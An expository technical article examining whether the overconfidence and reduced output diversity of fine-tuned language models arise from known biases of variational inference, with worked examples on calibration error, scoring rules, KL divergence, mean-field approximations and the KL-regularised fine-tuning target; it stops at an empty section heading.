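# Predicting language model miscalibration from the biases of approximate inference

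## What is the hypothesis, and what is needed to follow it?

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Developers first train it to predict text, then train it further on smaller, more selective data so that it answers questions and follows instructions. This further training, called fine-tuning, often has two unwanted effects. The model becomes more confident than it is accurate, and its answers to the same question become more alike.

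In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) tracked a model's confidence during training. They rewarded Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, for correct answers to mathematics problems and tested it on the 2024 AIME, a school competition. Its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the part of its calibration error that comes from overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362. The model was therefore badly overconfident before this training began. It was also more than a raw text predictor by then, because the Qwen3 models had already gone through reinforcement learning, according to *Know When You're Wrong* (2026). The experiment shows that further training made the existing overconfidence somewhat worse, but it doesn't show what caused the overconfidence in the first place.

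Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, had a cleaner starting point for studying the sameness of answers because they used Olmo 3, a model family whose developers released a copy from every stage of training. They drew sixteen answers per prompt across fifteen tasks. The two finished models kept 38% and 34% of the original model's variety of meaning. Some of that loss is welcome, since wrong answers add variety too. Different models also resemble one another, and *The One-Word Census* (2026) found 105 of them converging on the same one-word answers.

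A common form of fine-tuning is mathematically a case of variational inference, a method used in Bayesian statistics to approximate probability distributions that are too hard to compute exactly. Statisticians have long known that this method tends to understate uncertainty, and fine-tuned models may be overconfident and repetitive for the same reason.

### Calibration and how to score it

A forecaster is calibrated if stated confidence matches accuracy. In the example that Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give, 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 should include 80 correct ones. The usual summary of how far a model falls short is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, sort the answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by the bin's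 share of the answers:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy − confidence|

Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 0.9 confidence, of which 70 are right, and 100 answers at 0.6, of which 60 are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.2 and 0, and each bin holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10.

ECE can be zero even when a model's confidence doesn't separate likely answers from doubtful ones, which matters when people compare methods. The model above was right 130 times in 200, or 65% of the time, so its ECE would have been zero if it had given every answer a confidence of 0.65. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) warn of this in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* and add that ECE also depends on how one draws the bins.

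Proper scoring rules avoid the problem. A scoring rule assigns a penalty to a probability forecast once the outcome is known. It is proper if forecasters minimise their expected penalty by reporting their true belief, and strictly proper if any other report has a higher expected penalty. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the idea to the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who in 1950 wanted a score that a dishonest forecaster could not game. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The original model above scores 0.245. The flat 0.65 and the honest confidences of 0.7 and 0.6 have the same ECE, but the flat 0.65 scores 0.2275 and the honest confidences score 0.225, the best of the three.

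Log loss, the penalty used to train language models, is also strictly proper. It equals minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. If a forecaster believes an answer is right with probability 0.7, reporting 0.7 gives an average loss of 0.611 (using natural logarithms). Reporting 0.9 raises the average to 0.765, because the loss is much larger when the answer is wrong. A naive alternative is to score the forecaster by the stated probability of whichever outcome occurs, where higher is better. A report of r then scores 0.7r + 0.3(1 − r) on average, which is largest at r = 1, so the forecaster does best by claiming certainty despite believing 0.7.

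Propriety is a guarantee about the average loss over unlimited data, but real training sets are finite. Guo and colleagues found that image classifiers trained on log loss were overconfident, even though log loss is proper. Once a network classified nearly all its training examples correctly, it could still lower the loss by raising its confidence.

In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) distinguish sharpness from calibration, which helps relate two symptoms of fine-tuning, lost diversity and overconfidence. Sharpness is how concentrated a forecast is, and it can be measured without knowing the outcome. Calibration depends on both the forecasts and the outcomes. Narrower answers are sharper, but this doesn't harm calibration if accuracy rises to match. A model can therefore lose diversity without becoming overconfident, for instance by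 telling the same kind of story every time.

### The stages of training

A base model is trained only to predict text. Given a question about the capital of France, it may continue with more questions about capitals, since lists of questions are common in its data. This training minimises log loss, which is a proper scoring rule, so it pushes the model's probabilities towards the real frequencies of tokens. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) summarises measurements showing that base models are generally well calibrated on the next token and that later training makes their calibration markedly worse.

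Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues training with the same loss on pairs of prompts and good responses, which teaches the model the question-and-answer format. The loss is still proper, but it is now lowest when the model matches the example responses. If those all sound confident, a model that imitates them perfectly will sound confident too, however often it is wrong.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from comparisons. People choose between two responses, developers fit a reward model that predicts the choices, and they then train the language model to produce responses with high predicted reward. A reward model is an imperfect stand-in for human judgement, and unlimited pursuit of its scores can end in nonsense. The usual objective therefore includes a penalty:

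average reward − β × KL(model || reference model)

The KL term, defined below, measures how far the model has moved from a fixed reference, usually the SFT model. A larger β keeps the model closer to that reference, which leaves the optimiser less freedom to increase reward (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same kind of comparisons without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, measuring both against the reference model. β again controls how far the comparisons move the model from the reference model.

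Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program that checks the answer. The RLVR prompts in *OLMo-Detect* (2026) are mathematics problems and instructions with constraints that software can test. The basic reward has no term for calibrated confidence, so a correct guess gets the same reward as a correct answer backed by good reasons.

### Bayes' rule and the two directions of KL divergence

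Bayes' rule is a method for revising beliefs using evidence. We start with a prior, which is the probability of each hypothesis before seeing the evidence. We multiply each prior probability by the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true, then rescale the products so that they sum to one. The result is the posterior. Suppose a question has two candidate answers, A and B, each with prior probability 0.5, and a piece of evidence has probability 0.8 if A is right and 0.2 if B is right. The products are 0.4 and 0.1, so the posterior is 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B.

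With two candidates this is trivial. With every possible paragraph of English as a candidate, nobody can compute the rescaling. Variational inference instead picks a manageable family of distributions and searches it for the member q closest to the posterior p. "Closest" usually refers to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between two distributions. It comes in two directions:

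- Reverse KL, KL(q||p), averages log(q/p) over outcomes drawn from the approximation q.
- Forward KL, KL(p||q), averages log(p/q) over outcomes drawn from the target p.

Here is what each direction charges for four approximations to the posterior of 0.8 and 0.2.

| Probability q gives to A and B | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.2 (exact) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 (the prior, unrevised) | 0.223 | 0.193 |
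| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.181 | 0.429 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.223 | infinite |

If q rules out B altogether, forward KL is infinite, because B still has a probability of one fifth under p. Reverse KL is only 0.223, the same as for ignoring the evidence. It averages over q, which never produces B, so the missing outcome doesn't enter the average. People therefore call reverse KL "mode-seeking" (it can stay low when q covers only one peak of the target) and forward KL "mode-covering".

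The row of zeros is just as important. Both directions of KL have the same best solution, the posterior itself, whenever the approximating family contains it. Reverse KL therefore gives an overconfident answer only if the family excludes the posterior or the search stops before reaching it.

Fine-tuning can involve either direction of KL. SFT minimises log loss on example responses, which amounts to minimising forward KL from the distribution of those examples. Lambert shows that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimises reverse KL to a different target, a version of the reference model reweighted towards high reward. In the experiments Lambert reviews, models lost less of their old abilities under reinforcement learning than under SFT, although the usual intuition about the two directions predicts that SFT would preserve those abilities and reinforcement learning would destroy them.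 The proposed explanation is that this intuition depends on q having a single peak, whereas a language model has many peaks and training can move one while leaving the others in place.

### Three claims that can fail separately

The hypothesis is a chain:

1. Fine-tuning is approximate Bayesian inference.
2. Approximate inference errs in known ways, chiefly by understating uncertainty and missing some of the good alternatives.
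3. Those errors, and not something else, produce the overconfidence and loss of diversity in fine-tuned models.

The idea that fine-tuning is a form of inference comes from Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), who proved it for the penalised objective above in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. The reference model is the prior, the reward acts as evidence, and the reweighted model is the posterior. They used this result to explain why such training preserves a model's diversity. The penalty gives the model a whole distribution to match, whereas without it the best policy would put all its probability on the highest-reward texts. The hypothesis uses the same mathematics, but is meant to explain why so much diversity disappears anyway.

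Their proof does not cover all the training methods that developers use. Karouzos and colleagues note that the RLVR stage of Olmo 3 had no KL penalty, so its objective contains no prior. SFT has no explicit prior in its loss either, and it minimises the forward, mode-covering KL divergence. Yet in one of the Olmo 3 lines, SFT removed most of the diversity, which is hard to explain by reverse KL alone.

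The textbook examples of the known errors use deliberately simple families of distributions, such as a single bell curve fitted to a target with two peaks. A network with billions of weights is far more flexible and may come close enough to its target to make the textbook error negligible. The second claim would then be true in statistics but have little bearing on language models.

The causal claim looks to me like the most exposed of the three.

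Korbak and colleagues distinguish choosing the wrong target distribution from approximating the right one badly. Only the second is an inference error. GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the target is often at fault. They show that when the penalty is weak, or when all correct answers earn equal rewards, the target itself tends to concentrate its probability, whichever direction of KL the penalty uses, in which case even perfect inference would produce a collapsed model.

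Miscalibration could also have causes other than inference. Leng and colleagues (2025) found that reward models often score confident-sounding responses higher whether or not they are correct, and training against such a reward would teach overconfidence under any algorithm. But fine-tuning with a proper loss on suitable data can apparently repair calibration that an earlier stage damaged. In *Know When You're Wrong*, SFT on a model's own correct solutions, applied after reinforcement learning, lowered average ECE to 0.034, compared with 0.135 for a version given more reinforcement learning.

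### Three things called uncertainty

Much confusion in this subject comes from using one word for three quantities.

Spread over answers is the distribution that a model with fixed weights assigns to possible responses. Researchers read it from token probabilities or estimate it by sampling repeatedly and counting how often the answers agree. It mixes doubt with legitimate variety. For example, a model that spreads its probability over fifty opening lines for a story is not unsure of anything. Korbak and colleagues' result concerns this kind of spread.

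The spread of a distribution over weights represents uncertainty about which network the training data support. Many settings of the weights fit the data about equally well, and when they give different answers to a new question, that is a sign of missing knowledge. Ordinary fine-tuning produces a single setting and discards this information. Most classic results on variational inference in neural networks are about distributions over weights, so they do not automatically apply to a distribution over answers.

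A model's stated confidence is the text it generates when someone asks how sure it is. Training can change this text independently of the underlying token probabilities, which users normally don't see. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense stress that a model's token probabilities may be well calibrated while its stated confidence is badly calibrated, or the reverse.

Even two measures of the spread over answers can disagree. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) compared models before and after SFT and found that confidence computed from token probabilities tended to be too high, while confidence computed from agreement between samples tended to be too low. The spread also depends on how the question is phrased. In *Mapping from Meaning* (2025), the base version of Meta's Llama 2 was well calibrated on individual phrasings of a question, but the answers of the RLHF-trained chat version depended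 more on the wording. Sampling one phrasing many times would miss that variation and make the chat model look surer than it is.

There is little published evidence on the newest commercial systems. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration figures. OpenAI's earlier GPT-4 report was the exception, since it compared calibration before and after RLHF. Most tests of the hypothesis therefore rely on open models, where researchers can read the probabilities and compare successive training stages.

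## What errors does approximate Bayesian inference make?

The hypothesis depends on the statistical claim that approximate inference understates uncertainty. Statisticians can test this claim without a language model, on problems small enough to solve exactly, and it is only partly true. The error depends on the family of approximations, the direction of the KL divergence, whether the optimiser converges, and which quantity is examined. The same approximation can understate the uncertainty in every parameter of a model and still overstate the uncertainty in the predictions the model makes most often.

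### Variational inference, step by step

For a model with parameters θ, such as the weights of a regression, and data D, Bayes' rule reads:

p(θ|D) = p(D|θ) × p(θ) / p(D)

Here p(D|θ) is the likelihood and p(D) is the evidence, the sum over every possible θ that variational inference avoids computing. Gelberg, van der Ouderaa and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Inference Failures Under Model Symmetries*, describe the method for neural networks, and it goes like this:

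1. Choose a family of distributions that are easy to sample from, such as Gaussians (bell curves), and start from any member q.
2. Draw values of θ from q and use them to estimate the evidence lower bound, or ELBO, which is the average of log p(D|θ) over q, minus KL(q||prior).
3. Adjust the settings of q to raise the ELBO, and repeat until it stops rising.
4. Use the final q wherever the posterior was needed.

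Neither term of the ELBO contains the posterior or the evidence. The method works because of an identity:

ELBO = log p(D) − KL(q||posterior)

The evidence doesn't depend on q, so raising the ELBO lowers the reverse KL divergence from q to the posterior. In the earlier example with two candidate answers, the evidence was 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5, and its logarithm is −0.693. If q is the prior, the ELBO is −0.916, which is below the log evidence by the reverse KL divergence of 0.223. If q is the posterior, the ELBO reaches its maximum of −0.693.

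The ELBO rises with fit to the evidence and falls with distance from a prior. The penalised objective of RLHF has the same form, which is why Korbak and colleagues could treat it as an ELBO.

People use reverse KL mostly because it is convenient. Forward KL averages over the posterior, so estimating it requires samples from a distribution that nobody can compute (Soletskyi, Gabrié and Loureiro, 2024, *A theoretical perspective on mode collapse in variational inference*).

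### The mean-field variance formula

The most common family, the mean-field approximation, treats all parameters as independent to save computation and memory. A Gaussian over a million parameters has about half a trillion separate variances and covariances, and the mean-field version keeps only the million variances.

Assume the true posterior is Gaussian with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, which holds the variances on its diagonal and the covariances off it. The approximation q has mean m and one variance dᵢ for each parameter. The reverse KL divergence is then

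KL(q||p) = ½ [(μ − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ − m) + sum over i of (dᵢ (Σ⁻¹)ᵢᵢ − log dᵢ)] + constant

The part containing m is never negative and reaches zero at m = μ, so the approximation gets the mean exactly right. Each dᵢ appears in a term of its own, and the slope of that term is (Σ⁻¹)ᵢᵢ − 1/dᵢ. Setting the slope to zero gives

dᵢ = 1/(Σ⁻¹)ᵢᵢ

If two parameters each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9, the determinant of Σ is 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. Both diagonal entries of Σ⁻¹ are then 1/0.19, or about 5.26, so each approximate variance is 0.19 instead of 1.

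The approximate variance, 0.19, is the variance θ₁ would have if we knew the exact value of θ₂, which we don't. A 95% interval for θ₁ extends 1.96 either side of the mean under the true posterior but only 0.85 under the approximation, so the approximate interval contains θ₁ about 61% of the time.

*The Shrinkage-Delinkage Trade-off* (Margossian and Saul, 2023) proved that for a Gaussian target with any number of parameters, the mean-field variances are never too large, and at least one is too small whenever any parameters are correlated. The shrinkage gets worse with more parameters. If every pair has correlation 0.9, the approximate variance falls from 0.19 times the true variance with two parameters towards 0.1 times as their number grows. On real Bayesian models with non-Gaussian posteriors, the paper found that the variances were too small on average, though not in every case.

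Forward KL gives a different answer for the same target. When q treats the parameters as independent, forward KL splits into a separate fit for each one, and the best fit copies that parameter's own distribution. Each variance comes out as 1, which is correct. The approximation is still wrong, because it has lost the correlation:

| | Variance of each parameter | Variance of θ₁ + θ₂ | Variance of θ₁ − θ₂ | Determinant of the covariance matrix |
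|---|---|---|---|---|
| True posterior | 1 | 3.8 | 0.2 | 0.19 |
| Mean-field, reverse KL | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.036 |
| Mean-field, forward KL | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The determinant measures the volume that a distribution takes up. Reverse KL makes the volume about five times too small here, and forward KL makes it about five times too large. In *Variational Inference for Uncertainty Quantification*, Margossian, Pillaud-Vivien and Saul (2024) proved that if the target has correlations, an approximation without them can match at most one of the variances, the diagonal of Σ⁻¹, and the determinant. They also showed that a family of divergences between the two KLs gives variances in between, and that one member of this family gets the determinant right, which means it gets the variances and the diagonal of Σ⁻¹ wrong.

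Mean-field inference treats parameters as independent, so its errors depend on how strongly the parameters are correlated. Plummer (2026), in *Functional Bias and Tangent-Space Geometry in Variational Inference*, showed that these errors are small, to a first approximation, for summaries that add up functions of single parameters, and larger for summaries that depend on how parameters vary together. For two parameters with variance 1 and correlation ρ, the error is ρ² in each variance and ρ in the covariance. At ρ = 0.1, the estimated variance is 0.99 instead of 1, which hardly matters, but the estimated covariance is 0 instead of 0.1. At ρ = 0.9, both are badly wrong, with an estimated variance of 0.19 instead of 1 and an estimated covariance of 0 instead of 0.9.

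### When reverse KL picks one peak

Suppose the target has two equal peaks, each a Gaussian with standard deviation 1, and the approximation q is a single Gaussian. Then q can fit one peak or spread over both.

If the peaks are far apart, fitting q to just one gives a divergence of log 2, or about 0.69, because q is then twice as high as the target wherever q has any probability. Moving the other peak further away doesn't raise this divergence. Stretching q across both peaks puts probability in the valley between them, and the divergence grows as the valley deepens. When the peaks are close together, there is barely a valley, so stretching q gives a lower divergence.

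Gelberg and colleagues looked for the changeover experimentally by starting q exactly on one peak, which should favour mode-seeking, and then minimising reverse KL. When the peaks were less than about 5 standard deviations apart, q moved to the midpoint and ended up wider than either peak. At greater distances, it stayed on one peak. The threshold distance grew in proportion to the width of the peaks, from 1.25 for a standard deviation of 0.25 to 10 for a standard deviation of 2.

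Forward KL has no such threshold. A Gaussian fitted this way always has the same mean and variance as the target. When the peaks are 6 apart, the Gaussian has a variance of 10 and is centred between them, where the target is only about 2% as high as at its peaks.

Bridging peaks of the posterior can also introduce errors. Swapping two neurons in a neural network, along with their connections, changes the weights but not the function, so the posterior over weights has a huge number of equivalent peaks. If q stretches between two of them, it includes weights that fit the data worse than either peak. Gelberg and colleagues built an approximation that respects this symmetry and avoids the problem. On handwritten digits, it raised accuracy slightly in their widest network, from 95.43% to 95.55%.

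Mean-field inference can drop one of a target's peaks even when each parameter's distribution may take any shape. In *Mode Collapse of Mean-Field Variational Inference*, Sheng, Wu and González-Sanz (2025) studied targets such as one with peaks at (−3, −3) and (3, 3). Suppose the approximation q gives each parameter an even chance of being near −3 or 3. Because q treats the parameters as independent, it puts a quarter of its probability at each of four corners, but the target has almost no probability at two of them. Reverse KL heavily penalises putting probability there, so the best q concentrates near one peak. They proved that this happens whenever the peaks are far enough apart along two coordinates, however good the optimiser.

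If the target distribution has two peaks that don't overlap, and the parameters are independent within each, the best mean-field approximation puts all its probability on the heavier peak, even if that peak holds only 51% of the true probability. If the split is exactly 50 to 50, there are two equally good solutions, one on each peak. The even split is therefore an exception to a result in *Symmetry Guarantees Statistic Recovery in Variational Inference* (Marks, Paccagnan and van der Wilk, 2026), which shows that variational inference with a suitably symmetric family recovers the mean of a symmetric target exactly, provided there is only one best approximation.

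Sheng and colleagues could remove the problem in their two-peak example by rotating the coordinates by 45 degrees. Both peaks then lie along one axis and the other axis has a single peak, so the independence assumption holds. The target had two peaks in both coordinate systems, but reverse KL dropped one only when the family couldn't represent both.

### Flexible families can still collapse

If the approximating family contains the target distribution, the target minimises KL divergence in both directions, so the optimum is not mode-seeking. An optimiser may still fail to find that optimum.

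Soletskyi and colleagues tested this on a target distribution with two peaks, holding one third and two thirds of the probability. One approximation they used was a normalising flow, a neural network that reshapes a simple distribution into a complicated one and can represent both peaks. When the peaks were 5 standard deviations apart, the trained flow covered both, but at 6.2 it could lose one. A mixture of two Gaussians also lost a peak, even though it can represent the target exactly.

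The mixture q can fail in two ways. Sometimes both components drift to the same peak. In other runs, one component reaches a peak and the other's weight shrinks towards zero. The shrinking weight also slows that component's movement, because the gradient on a component is proportional to its weight. In both cases the training signal comes only from samples of q, so once q stops producing samples near a peak, the signal contains no information about that peak.

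Below a critical separation, the mixture always reached the target eventually, but it could look collapsed for a long time first. This phase lasts for an estimated time proportional to e^(R²), where R is the distance from the centre to each peak. Increasing R from 2 to 3 makes it about 148 times longer. Anyone who stopped training early would see a collapsed model and might blame the objective. Above the critical separation, the outcome could depend on the starting point. When the mixture's weights were held at their correct values, restarting from another random seed sometimes avoided the collapse.

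A language model can also represent a very wide range of distributions, so this training failure is a better candidate explanation for its lost diversity than the textbook one, in which the approximation is limited to a single bell curve.

### Too sure of the weights, too unsure of the predictions

The errors described so far are in a model's parameters, but people who use a model usually care about its predictions. Mean-field variational inference tends to underestimate the variance of the parameters, yet it can overestimate the variance of the predictions. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (Odgers, Riegler and colleagues, 2026) shows this for Bayesian linear regression, where the exact posterior is available for comparison.

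A regression that predicts y as θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ plus noise can have the posterior from the earlier example, with variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. This happens when x₁ and x₂ mostly had opposite signs and similar sizes in the training data. Such data tightly constrain the difference θ₁ − θ₂ but give almost no information about the sum θ₁ + θ₂.

The uncertainty in a prediction at input x, leaving the noise aside, is xᵀΣx. Two inputs of length 1 are enough to see the pattern. They point along the eigenvectors of Σ, which are the long and short axes of the ellipse that the posterior forms:

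| Input direction | Exact variance | Mean-field variance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = x₂ (rare in training) | 1.9 | 0.19 | 0.1 |
| x₁ = −x₂ (common in training) | 0.1 | 0.19 | 1.9 |

The approximation's variance is a tenth of the true variance in the direction that the data hardly covered, and nearly twice the true variance in the direction they covered well. These two ratios average exactly 1, and Odgers and colleagues proved that this holds for any number of parameters. The ratios add up to the sum of dᵢ(Σ⁻¹)ᵢᵢ, and the variance formula makes every term in that sum equal to 1. If the approximation understates variance along some eigenvectors, it must overstate it along others. They say they have no intuitive explanation for why the average is exactly 1.

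Whether mean-field inference overstates or understates predictive variance depends on the inputs users supply. If the prior variance of each weight was 2, more than 99% of the variation in the training inputs lay along x₁ = −x₂. Averaged over inputs like those, the mean-field predictive variance is 1.81 times the exact one. Averaged over inputs spread equally in all directions, it is only 0.19 times the exact one. Odgers and colleagues proved more generally that when all weights have independent priors of equal variance, mean-field inference never understates the average predictive variance on data distributed like the training data.

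The effect can be extreme when there are many parameters and the data vary in only a few directions. Suppose the prior variance is 1 and the data reduce the exact variance to 0.01 along a single direction that involves all parameters equally. The mean-field variance in that direction is 0.02 with 2 parameters, but with 1,024 it is 0.91, close to the prior variance. This happens because the formula uses the diagonal of Σ⁻¹, which averages precision over all directions, so a single informative direction has little effect when there are many parameters.

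The proofs cover only linear models. Odgers and colleagues describe their evidence for neural networks as preliminary. They trained two networks on the same simple curve with a mean-field method, and the one with 512 units per layer had much wider uncertainty bands than the one with 16. They also cite earlier work in which the predictions of very wide mean-field networks reverted to the prior.

A mean-field approximation over a model's weights would tend to produce underconfidence on familiar questions and overconfidence on unfamiliar ones. The simplest form of the hypothesis, that this approximation causes general overconfidence, therefore doesn't explain why models are overconfident on familiar questions too.

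### Cold posteriors

A cold posterior is the posterior raised to the power 1/T, with a temperature T below 1, and then rescaled to sum to one. If the posterior gives two hypotheses probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, a temperature of 0.5 squares them to 0.64 and 0.04, and rescaling gives 0.94 and 0.06. For a Gaussian posterior, cooling keeps the mean and multiplies every variance by T.

In Bayesian deep learning, cooling an approximate posterior often improves a neural network's predictions, though this should be unnecessary if the model and prior are right and the inference is exact. Odgers and colleagues trace this puzzle, called the cold posterior effect, to a 2020 paper by Wenzel and colleagues. Other researchers have attributed the effect to wrong priors, wrong likelihoods, and data augmentation (training on altered copies of the same examples).

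Odgers and colleagues add an explanation that needs none of these. If mean-field predictions are too uncertain on familiar data, shrinking all the variances brings them closer to the exact predictions. In the example, a temperature of 0.53 corrects the direction x₁ = −x₂, but the other direction would need a temperature of 10, so no single temperature corrects both. Similarly, on a standard regression dataset, they found that temperatures below 1 matched the exact predictions best on familiar test data, while unfamiliar test data needed higher temperatures, often above 1.

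I find this explanation convincing for linear models and unproven for large networks, where the other causes could be at work as well.

Unlike cooling, tempering raises only the likelihood to the power 1/T. It generally shifts the mean as well as narrowing the spread, and it is more similar than cooling to using a small KL coefficient in fine-tuning. Cooling and tempering both change the target distribution, so either can make it too narrow even if the inference is perfect.

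### Amortisation error

Ordinary variational inference solves a new optimisation problem for each dataset. Amortised inference trains one network that takes in a dataset and directly outputs an approximate posterior. The network minimises the average divergence over many datasets, so its approximation for any particular one may be worse than a separate optimisation would find, and this shortfall is called the amortisation error.

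Mittal, Bracher and colleagues (2025), in *Amortized In-Context Bayesian Posterior Estimation*, compared amortised networks with slower methods that start afresh on each dataset. On linear regression with 100 inputs, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a method for sampling from the exact posterior, had a prediction loss of 18.7, while the best amortised network had a loss of 28.7. That network was a transformer, the type of network behind language models, trained with reverse KL to output a mean-field Gaussian.

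A more flexible family didn't help. The same transformer with a normalising flow scored 29.4. Replacing the transformer with either of two other architectures, while keeping the family and objective the same, roughly doubled the loss, to 60.2 and 62.8. In this task, then, much of the error came from the network that produced the posteriors.

The gap nearly closed on a regression problem with one input, at 0.39 against 0.37. On classification with 100 inputs, the amortised transformer was more accurate than Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, 68.7% against 62.1%. We can't tell from loss and accuracy whether the posteriors were too narrow or too wide, and the definition of amortisation error doesn't imply either one.

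A language model answers every prompt with the same weights, so it is amortised in this sense too.

### Point estimates

Ordinary training produces a single setting of the weights. In Bayesian terms, this is a posterior with all its probability on one point, which is also what a cold posterior becomes as T approaches zero. Such a posterior has no uncertainty about the weights, even where the data don't determine them.

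Suppose two networks fit the data equally well, but for a new yes-or-no question one gives "yes" a probability of 0.99 and the other gives it 0.31. Bayesian prediction averages the two, which gives "yes" a probability of 0.65. Training returns only one of the networks, so the model gives either 0.99 to "yes" or 0.69 to "no", for an average confidence of 0.84. The confidence of the combined prediction can never be higher than this average.

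A point estimate may predict better than a poor approximate posterior. In Odgers and colleagues' 1,024-parameter experiment, a point estimate (the single best setting of the weights) predicted familiar data far better than mean-field inference did. The exact variance on that data was close to zero, so the point estimate was less wrong in assuming zero variance than mean-field inference was in falling back to the prior.

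Approximate inference can also get the point estimate wrong. *Beyond prediction* (Westling and McCormick, 2019) studies parameter estimates obtained by maximising a variational bound instead of the true likelihood. Depending on the model and the approximation, these estimates may converge to the wrong value even with unlimited data.

### What each error predicts, and when

- Mean-field inference with reverse KL should give variances that are too small for correlated parameters. Its predictions should be too unsure on familiar inputs and too sure on some unfamiliar ones. The proofs assume a Gaussian posterior and, for predictions, linear regression with equal independent priors. A family that can represent the correlations removes the error.
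- A family too simple for its target should lose whole peaks under reverse KL if the peaks are far apart. If they are close together, a single Gaussian should bridge them and come out wider than either. Forward KL should bridge them at any distance.
- Failed optimisation should also lose peaks, even when the family contains the target. The result should vary with the starting point, the separation of the peaks and the length of training.
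- A cold or tempered target should produce answers that are too concentrated even when inference is exact. Better optimisation won't help, but raising the temperature will.
- Amortisation should cause errors that differ from case to case and have no fixed direction. They should shrink with a better network or with extra optimisation on the individual case.
- Point estimates should cause overconfidence mainly where the data leave the weights undetermined and equally good networks disagree. Averaging over several networks should reduce it.

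## What distribution does KL-regularised fine-tuning aim at?

In ordinary Bayesian statistics, the model and the data determine the posterior, and statisticians judge an approximation against it. Developers who fine-tune a language model choose the posterior, usually without writing it down, when they pick a reward, a reference model and a KL coefficient β. They can easily choose a posterior that is too narrow even before any approximation.

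### Deriving the target

Fix a prompt and let y stand for a complete response to it. Write r(y) for the reward of y, π_ref(y) for its probability under the reference model, q(y) for its probability under the model in training, and E_q[…] for an average over responses drawn from q. Training tries to maximise

J(q) = E_q[r(y)] − β × KL(q||π_ref)

Korbak and colleagues show that this is the same as minimising a reverse KL divergence to another distribution. Their proof sets β to 1, and the steps here keep it general:

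1. The KL penalty is also an average over q, so both terms fit inside one average: J(q) = E_q[r(y) − β log q(y) + β log π_ref(y)]
2. Take out a factor of −β: J(q) = −β E_q[log q(y) − log π_ref(y) − r(y)/β]
3. Since r(y)/β is the logarithm of exp(r(y)/β), the last two terms merge: J(q) = −β E_q[log q(y) − log(π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β))]
4. The product π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) doesn't sum to one over all responses. Call its sum Z, and define the target distribution π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.
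5. Replacing the product with Z × π*(y) gives J(q) = β log Z − β × KL(q||π*)

Z doesn't depend on q, and the KL divergence is zero only when q equals π*, so π* is the objective's only optimum. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same formula with a Lagrange multiplier and describes the result as the base model with an exponential tilt towards reward.

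Two KL divergences are easy to confuse here. The penalty in the objective J measures the distance from the reference model, while the divergence in step 5 measures the distance from the target π*. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen and colleagues add that the gradient of J is −β times the gradient of the second divergence, so gradient ascent on J moves the model in the same direction as gradient descent on that divergence.

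### Prior, likelihood and evidence

Korbak and colleagues also derive the objective from the other end, starting with an inference problem. Suppose a judge approves a text y with probability exp(r(y)). This requires rewards of zero or less, since no probability exceeds one. The reward could be the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive, for example. Bayes' rule then gives the texts that the reference model would have written, given that the judge approved:

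P(y | approved) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)) / P(approved)

This is π* with β = 1. The bound on the evidence takes four lines:

log P(approved) = log of the sum over y of π_ref(y) exp(r(y))

= log E_q[π_ref(y) exp(r(y)) / q(y)]

≥ E_q[log(π_ref(y) exp(r(y)) / q(y))]

= E_q[r(y)] − KL(q||π_ref)

The inequality holds because the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality). The last line is the fine-tuning objective. With a general β, the parts correspond as follows:

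| Bayesian inference | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | A complete response y |
| Prior | π_ref(y) |
| Likelihood | exp(r(y)/β), up to a constant factor |
| Evidence | Z |
| Posterior | π*(y) |
| Approximating family | Every distribution the network's weights can express |
| ELBO | J(q)/β |

The earlier example with two candidate answers fits this scheme. Its likelihoods correspond to rewards of log 0.8 = −0.223 and log 0.2 = −1.609. A model that stays at the reference has an average reward of −0.916 and no KL penalty, so its total is −0.916. The target, which gives the answers probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, has an average reward of −0.500 and a penalty of 0.193, for a total of −0.693. These totals equal the two ELBO values from before.

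The requirement that rewards be zero or less is hardly restrictive. Adding the same constant to every reward multiplies every exp(r(y)/β) and Z by the same factor, which cancels. A developer can therefore shift any bounded reward below zero without changing the target, although multiplying the rewards by a constant does change it.

### Modelling errors and inference errors

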